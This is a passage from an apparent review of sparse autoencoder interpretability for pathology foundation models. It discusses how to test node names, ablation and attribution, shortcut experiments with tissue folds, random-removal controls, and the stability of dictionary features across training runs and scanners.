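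Scoring terms by similarity gave an F1 of 0.11 and did not differ significantly from choosing them at random (p = 0.58). SCOPE, which makes the terms compete once for the whole slide, reached 0.50. Using fewer terms explains only part of this gap. Keeping only the 25 most similar terms per patch gave 0.31, but making the terms compete within each patch, again with about 25 per patch, gave 0.47. For lobular breast cancer, similarity scored 0.00 and SCOPE 0.54.

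The random baseline is useful because some descriptions are easy to match by luck. For basal-like breast cancer, random terms scored 0.23, higher than similarity (0.20). Without the baseline, a reader might have thought that similarity did better than chance.

Using one language model as both writer and judge could inflate the scores, especially because the judge was instructed to be generous with related terms. But a pathologist also graded 47 of the explanations, and those grades correlated with the judge's at 0.87. This supports the ranking of the methods more than the exact scores, because a judge that was always slightly too generous could have the same correlation.

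Precision, the share of claims that were correct, was higher with fewer terms per slide. Recall was highest at an intermediate number, because a short list omitted important features and a long one made them hard to pick out. When the team added missing reference terms to the list of 989, recall rose by 8 percentage points on average, so some features had been missed because the vocabulary lacked terms for them.

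A perfect score may be impossible. References from the literature tend to be general, so a correct but very specific claim can count as an error and lower precision. The slides may also lack a feature that textbooks describe, which lowers recall. Other errors were real, and the pathologist often found terms that would not be expected in the organ. In one vision-language model, the directions for "clear nucleus" and "corp rond" (an abnormal rounded skin cell) were nearly identical, although the terms mean different things.

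A method can describe a disease well but still label individual patches inaccurately. Lazard and colleagues found that sparse competition gave much better overall descriptions than similarity did, but scored individual terms less accurately on representative patches. When two related terms compete, the method may assign the entire score to one and none to the other, even if both fit the patch.

SCOPE's components have names from the start, so these results do not test the names that pathologists gave to PICASSO's or ProtoMIL's nodes. Researchers could adapt the benchmark to test those names by writing one description from the pathologists' labels for the nodes that matter most to a classifier, and another after shuffling the labels among the nodes. If both descriptions matched the reference equally well, the original labels would be too general to explain that classifier.

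## Whether the model relies on the named feature

A node's label can match cell counts, gene activity and pathologists' outlines even if the classifier doesn't use that node for a prediction, because none of those measurements involves the classifier. To find out whether the classifier uses it, researchers have to change the node's activation and see whether the prediction changes, or calculate how sensitive the prediction is to that activation.

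### Ablation and attribution

Ablation sets a node's activation to zero and runs the classifier again. If $G(c)$ is the classifier's score for a patch with activations $c$, the effect of removing node $j$ is

$$A_j = G(c) - G(c \text{ with } c_j = 0)$$

Attribution divides the score among the nodes without removing any of them. Kim and colleagues use a method called integrated gradients. It scales all the activations up together from zero to their real values and averages how strongly the score responds to node $j$ along the way:

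$$IG_j = c_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G(\alpha c)}{\partial c_j}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions of all the nodes add up to the difference between the actual score and the score with every node switched off.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose a detector's tumour score is the sum of two activations, "large nuclei" and "sheets of tumour cells", capped at 1. A patch activates both nodes at 1 and also activates a correctly named lymphocyte node that does not affect the score.

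| Node | Activation | Fall in score when removed alone | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large nuclei | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sheets of tumour cells | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lymphocytes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the nodes one at a time makes all three look useless, because either of the first two is enough to keep the score at 1. Attribution identifies the two that matter, but it relies on scaled-down activations that real tissue may never produce, and a node's share of 0.5 can't be used to predict the effect of removing it. A sensible procedure is to rank the nodes by attribution, then remove the top ones together to check the ranking. Nodes probably back each other up in this way in PICASSO, which has several for lymphocytes and several for glandular tumour.

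### Five nodes in a tumour detector

Kim and colleagues followed this procedure with their detector of breast cancer in lymph nodes. They took 1,000 images that the detector had classified as tumour and switched off the detector's nodes in order of attribution. Switching off the top five changed the classification to "normal" in more than 80% of the images.

This is good evidence that the detector's decisions depend on a few nodes, but weaker evidence about which features those nodes represent. The preprint's main text names only the two nodes with the most influence on average, "Neoplastic epithelial cell" and "Lymphocytes near the neoplastic epithelial cells", while the 80% figure is for five nodes combined. If the team ranked the nodes separately for each image, the five would also differ between images.

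As a baseline, the team switched off nodes in random order. The value of this baseline depends on which nodes were eligible. Each patch has only 30 active nodes out of 40,960, and switching off an inactive node has no effect. Five nodes drawn from the whole dictionary would include an active one on only about one patch in 270. Drawing five from the 30 active nodes would give a much better comparison. Using five active nodes with activations as high as those of the top five would be better still, because the detector may output "normal" whenever an embedding has lost its largest components.

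Researchers can also turn nodes up. Kim and colleagues simulated a treatment by turning up lymphocyte nodes in the tumour regions of 76 breast cancer patients' slides, and a survival model then predicted lower risk. The model evidently responds to those nodes, although this doesn't show that adding lymphocytes would help the patients. The preprint's statistics are also inconsistent. A Mann–Whitney U of 3,827 with 76 patients in each group gives a p-value of about 0.0005, but the preprint reports 4.35 × 10⁻³¹.

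### The tissue-fold case

In most of these experiments, nobody knows beforehand what the classifier relies on. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by building a classifier with a known fault.

The team first had to find the nodes for tissue folds, which form when a thin slice of tissue doubles over on the glass. The classifier they had trained on 2,000 hand-labelled patches gave them a short list of candidates. They then changed each candidate's activation and checked whether a fold appeared or faded in the generated images, which it did for five nodes.

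Next, they trained a tumour classifier on a deliberately biased dataset in which folds occurred with normal tissue, so the classifier could learn that a fold means "normal". In the external test set, folds occurred with tumour instead. The team measured sensitivity, the share of tumour images that the classifier called tumour, and averaged it over ten ways of splitting the data.

| Test | Sensitivity | Tumours missed per 1,000 |
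|---|---|---|
| Validation images with the same bias as the training set | 0.990 | 10 |
| External images with the bias reversed | 0.612 | 388 |
| The same external images with the fold nodes set to zero | 0.950 | 50 |

Setting the nodes to zero recovered almost 90% of the lost sensitivity without retraining the classifier, so the nodes carried most of what it had learned from folded patches. This result is more convincing than an ablation in a model whose shortcuts are unknown, because the team had planted this shortcut themselves.

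The preprint's main text reports only sensitivity, however, which would also rise if a change made the classifier call everything tumour. The normal images in the reversed test set had no folds, so they provided little evidence about normal tissue with folds. The team could settle this by measuring how often the repaired classifier calls folded normal tissue "tumour". The test was also easier than a real audit, in which nobody knows which shortcut to look for and the artifact is usually less strongly linked to the diagnosis.

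### Removing artifacts and retraining

Sun and colleagues looked for shortcuts that no one had planted. ProtoMIL makes this fairly easy because its classifier uses the node activations directly. For each slide, a node's contribution to a class is the sum, over all patches, of its activation on the patch times the attention the model gives that patch times a fixed weight for the class. The class score is the sum of all the nodes' contributions plus a constant.

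On the prostate slides, three of the ten nodes that contributed most had no diagnostic meaning. One responded to out-of-focus areas and two to the border of the tissue. The team set these and the other artifact nodes to zero and retrained the classifier.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon16 (lymph nodes) | 0.907 | 0.926 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
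| PANDA (prostate) | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

The changes are small. With about 130 test slides in Camelyon16, the rise in accuracy amounts to two or three slides.

The first classifier may still have relied on the artifacts, since three of these nodes were among its top contributors. The retrained classifier could learn to use other evidence, so the result shows that a classifier can work without those nodes. To measure how much the first classifier depended on them, the team would have had to switch them off without retraining, as Kim and colleagues did with the folds.

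The result also does not show that the new classifier is unaffected by artifacts. Some ProtoMIL nodes are polysemantic, so information about blur or ink could still reach the classifier through a node named for something else. The test slides also came from the same collections as the training slides, so a classifier that relies on artifacts may perform as well on them as it did in training. Slides from a hospital with different artifacts would be a better test of whether removing the nodes made the classifier more reliable.

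### Why random removals are needed

Any ablation damages the classifier's input, which can distort its output whatever the missing part represented. Zafeiriou and colleagues measured this effect in a grading network that uses all 2,048 node activations to assign Gleason patterns to small squares of tissue. They removed the named nodes for each pattern and counted how many squares still received that pattern. They then repeated this on 100 slides with 20 random sets of unnamed nodes, each matching the named set in size and in how often its nodes were active.

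| Nodes removed | Number of nodes | Change in calls of that pattern, 506 slides | Same removal, 100 slides | Range for 20 random sets, 100 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 3 (well-formed glands) | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| Pattern 4 (cribriform, poorly formed and fused glands) | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| Pattern 5 (cords, solid groups, comedonecrosis) | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

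In the last column, removing one random set changed the number of pattern 5 calls by almost a third, and removing another reduced it by 15%. A 15% fall after removing a named set would therefore not be enough to show that the model relies on it. The actual falls are far outside the random range. The random sets also had to be matched for activity, because most nodes in a sparse dictionary are off most of the time, and removing rarely active ones would have made the named nodes look important by comparison.

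The control doesn't fully distinguish whether the network relies on these gland shapes in particular or on nodes that respond to tumour in general. The named nodes make up 3.4% of the dictionary but carry a median of 42% of the total activation on tumour, compared with 12% on other tissue. A random set could be active as often as the named nodes but respond mostly to muscle or stroma, so removing it would take away little of the evidence for any kind of tumour. Random sets matched for activity on tumour would separate the two explanations.

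Another of the team's results partly fills this gap. Removing the well-formed gland nodes nearly eliminated pattern 3 calls, but it raised pattern 4 calls by 52% and pattern 5 calls by 19%. The network still classified much of the tissue as cancer but gave it a higher grade, as one would expect if those nodes had provided the evidence that the glands were well formed.

Removing all 34 named nodes left about half of the pattern 4 calls in place. Zafeiriou and colleagues attribute this to evidence in unnamed nodes, and point out that glomeruloid glands, one form of pattern 4, have no named set. A list of the named features would therefore be a seriously incomplete explanation of a pattern 4 grade. The near-total effect for pattern 3 may be partly due to the extra training, which encouraged the model to concentrate the evidence for each structure in a few nodes. In an ordinary dictionary, the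 same evidence might be spread over many more.

### A wrong name survives ablation

The effect of an ablation depends on the activations and the classifier, not on the name the pathologist gave the node. If switching off a node lowers the tumour score from 0.95 to 0.30, the drop is the same whether the pathologist called the node "large nuclei", "dark nuclei" or "blue ink".

In the Gleason study, for example, removing the five "comedonecrosis" nodes eliminated 65% of pattern 5 calls. This shows that the network depends on those nodes to recognise pattern 5, but it is no evidence that the network depends on the dead tissue they are named for. Comedonecrosis was the best-fitting name for only one of the five nodes, and most of the five are also in the set for cords of tumour cells. The check on single nodes suggests that cords better explain much of the effect.

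Choosing between two possible names for a feature requires cases in which the names lead to different predictions. Suppose a tumour detector relies on a node whose top patches all show cells with large, dark nuclei.

| Patch | Prediction if the node means "large nuclei" | Prediction if it means "dark nuclei" |
|---|---|---|
| Large, dark nuclei | Active | Active |
| Large, pale nuclei | Active | Inactive |
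| Small, dark nuclei | Inactive | Active |

The panel contains only patches with large, dark nuclei, so neither the panel nor ablation on its patches can show whether the detector relies on size or darkness. Patches with large, pale nuclei or small, dark nuclei can, and lymphocytes provide plenty of the small, dark ones. This matters because a detector that relies on darkness could fail at a hospital with a paler stain, while one that relies on size probably would not.

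When real patches of the right kind are scarce, researchers can edit images instead. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched nodes to concepts that people had annotated, then changed one attribute of an image at a time. Their score measures whether the matched nodes respond selectively and in the expected direction. In the example above, darkening the nuclei without enlarging them should not change the response of a true "large nuclei" node. In tests on two general image models, CLIP and DINOv2, they found that making the dictionary larger relative to the embedding can make the nodes respond less faithfully. PICASSO's dictionary is 32 times as long as the embedding, so its nodes would be worth testing this way.

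Researchers therefore have to run naming tests and ablation on the same node. The fold nodes come closest to having had both. The team found them with labelled patches, checked them in generated images, and then showed that a classifier trained to use folds depended on these nodes.

### Are the nodes the foundation model's own units?

Even a node with a well-tested name and a large effect on predictions might be a product of the sparse autoencoder. Saying that "the model has a lymphocyte concept" implies that the foundation model organises tissue into these units and that the autoencoder only found them. If so, retraining the autoencoder should recover the same units.

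The model often doesn't rely on the named feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same language model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They matched the nodes of the two dictionaries and counted two nodes as shared if both their encoder rows and their decoder columns pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle). The dictionaries shared 42% of their nodes in a small language model with about 32,000 nodes per dictionary, and 30% in a larger model with 131,000 nodes per dictionary. When the team compared nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35% of the nodes in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

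Many of the unmatched nodes were still easy to interpret. A node with a coherent panel may therefore not reappear in a second run, and a single dictionary probably misses nodes that a pathologist could have named. Overlap was lower with TopK, which PICASSO uses, than with the L1 penalty. It also fell as dictionaries grew and as more nodes were active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a sharper drop as more nodes were active, with about 64% of nodes stable when 64 were active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. PICASSO's limit of 30 active nodes is encouraging, but *Histoscope* uses 250. These percentages come from text and may not hold for tissue.

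Instability may matter less for explaining predictions than one would expect from these numbers. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable nodes carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable node has little effect. Groups of unstable nodes also tend to cover the same region of the embedding space in every run but divide it differently. For example, two dictionaries might both represent variation in gland size and shape, but one might have a node for each property while the other has nodes for "large round glands" and "small irregular glands". The foundation model would contain the same information in both cases, but a pathologist would name the nodes differently.

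### Nodes that combine simpler concepts

The size of the dictionary also affects what counts as one concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the nodes in language-model dictionaries form a complete list of indivisible units. When they inserted nodes from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. They also trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder columns of the first. It split a node for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

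The team explains that training favours such combinations because it rewards sparsity, which means using few active nodes. Suppose each image shows one of three shapes in one of three colours. A dictionary with six nodes, three for shape and three for colour, needs two active nodes to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine nodes can give every combination its own node, so it needs only one. Training can therefore push a larger dictionary to merge concepts that the underlying model may keep separate.

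This applies to PICASSO's node "Lymphocytes near the neoplastic epithelial cells". The foundation model may well represent this combination as a single feature, but the autoencoder, with 40,960 nodes available, could also have learned a combined node only because doing so saves an active slot. Training a smaller dictionary on the same embeddings, or splitting the node's decoder column as Leask and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations. The ablation can't, because removing the node would affect the detector in either case.

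### Dictionaries with random parts

A harsher test is to run the whole procedure where there is little or nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, a second language model could describe the resulting nodes about as accurately as nodes from trained models. Some of the structure probably comes from the text itself and remains after the random network processes it.

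Nodes from random networks tended to respond to one particular word or word fragment, while those from trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. In pathology, the equivalent of a single-word node might be one that responds to "many small purple dots". An untrained network could preserve that pattern from the image, and a pathologist who saw the patches that activated the node most might reasonably write "lymphocytes". A node for cribriform glands would be harder to explain this way. PICASSO and ProtoMIL report no comparison with an untrained image model. Including panels from an untrained model among those the pathologists review would show which kinds of names require the model to have learned anything about tissue.

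In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, each decoder column started in a random direction and had to stay within about 37 degrees of it (two random directions in such a space are usually close to 90 degrees apart). These restricted autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on causal editing (0.73 compared with 0.72), which tests whether changing nodes alters one property of the model's behaviour without altering others.

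Editing directions in the embedding flipped tumour calls in PICASSO, which shows that the detector is sensitive to those directions. The result is much weaker evidence that the foundation model represents tumour cells along exactly those directions. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some will be close enough to a useful one for an edit to work, even if training has hardly moved them.

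The same team also made artificial embeddings from 3,200 known features to count how many each autoencoder recovered. The setup resembles PICASSO's, with 32 features for every number in the embedding and about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. TopK did best, recovering 43% and missing mainly rare ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. Tissue features vary widely in frequency, so 43% is the more relevant figure. PICASSO's dictionary explains over 80% of the variance, but these results show that this figure can't establish how many of the foundation model's features the dictionary contains.

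### The part the nodes leave out

The variance that the reconstruction misses, up to a fifth in PICASSO, causes a separate problem for ablation. Kim and colleagues' attributions add up to the whole prediction made from the reconstructed embedding, so they leave out anything the reconstruction omits. If a detector partly relied on a rare pattern that the dictionary had missed, removing nodes would not reveal it. Researchers can check for this by adding the missing part back to the embedding after removing the nodes. If far fewer tumour calls then flip, the detector uses information that the nodes don't contain.

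ProtoMIL and the Gleason network avoid this problem because they were trained on the activations and never receive the original embedding. Their nodes are the classifier's inputs, so an ablation measures reliance on them directly, whether the nodes are the foundation model's natural units or an arbitrary division of its output. The Gleason network loses little accuracy this way. In a matched comparison, a network using the nodes scored 0.728 for overlap with the reference outlines (1 is perfect), compared with 0.742 for one using the embeddings. On biopsies from another hospital, the network using the nodes did better on patterns 4 and 5.

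### Stability tests in pathology

Zafeiriou and colleagues knew of the work on random starting points, so they included independently trained dictionaries in their repeated alignment runs. Every map except the one for comedonecrosis kept its accuracy.

This is good evidence that a name can remain useful after retraining, but it only partly addresses the concern about nodes. Each map adds up a set of nodes, and the same outlines guided every run, so the maps could agree even if no single node had a counterpart in another run. The result fits Gerasimov and colleagues' view that the information is reproducible but its division into nodes is not. The removal experiments used only one of the alignments, so it is also unknown whether the falls of 49% to 98% would be similar with another dictionary.

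*EXPOSE* by Witte and colleagues tested a different kind of stability, across scanners. The team used 8,141 images from each of two scanners, showing the same prostate tissue cores. They trained a linear classifier to identify the scanner from the node activations. Because the tissue was identical, any difference had to come from the imaging, which makes this an unusually clean way to find scanner-related nodes. Many of the highest-ranked nodes responded to the same tissue on both scanners, but apparently with different strength. A pathologist looking at the panels for these nodes could name the tissue correctly without learning that the activation also depended on the scanner.

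The team then masked the nodes most indicative of the second scanner and trained a model to predict relapse within five years, using only images from the first scanner.

| Input to the relapse model | Mean AUROC, the two scanners | Mean AUROC, four unseen preparation or scanning conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 nodes | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 nodes masked | 0.696 | 0.610 |
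| 3,500 nodes masked | 0.692 | 0.622 |

The gains are small, and the best result under unseen conditions came from masking 3,500 nodes, or 91% of the dictionary, which are hard to describe as "the scanner nodes". The team ranked nodes from most indicative of the second scanner to most indicative of the first, so the 340 that remained were those most indicative of the first scanner and still carried scanner information. A model with only 340 inputs may also have had less opportunity to overfit. Masking 3,500 random nodes would show how much of the gain comes from that.

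The team did use random masking as a control for another measure, which compares how often neighbouring embeddings share a relapse outcome with how often they share a scanner. Masking the scanner-related nodes steadily improved this measure, while masking random nodes made little difference until more than a thousand were masked. This supports the claim that scanner information is partly concentrated in particular nodes. The relapse results are averages over five random seeds, and most varied by less than one percentage point between runs. However, the team did not match individual nodes across runs.

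Neither study therefore shows how many named pathology nodes would reappear in a second dictionary. For PICASSO, training another dictionary takes far less time than naming its nodes, so researchers could train two or three dictionaries first, match their nodes, and give priority to those that appear in all of them. A single run may even be enough for a rough selection. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* used six statistics from one dictionary to predict which nodes would be stable, with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone.
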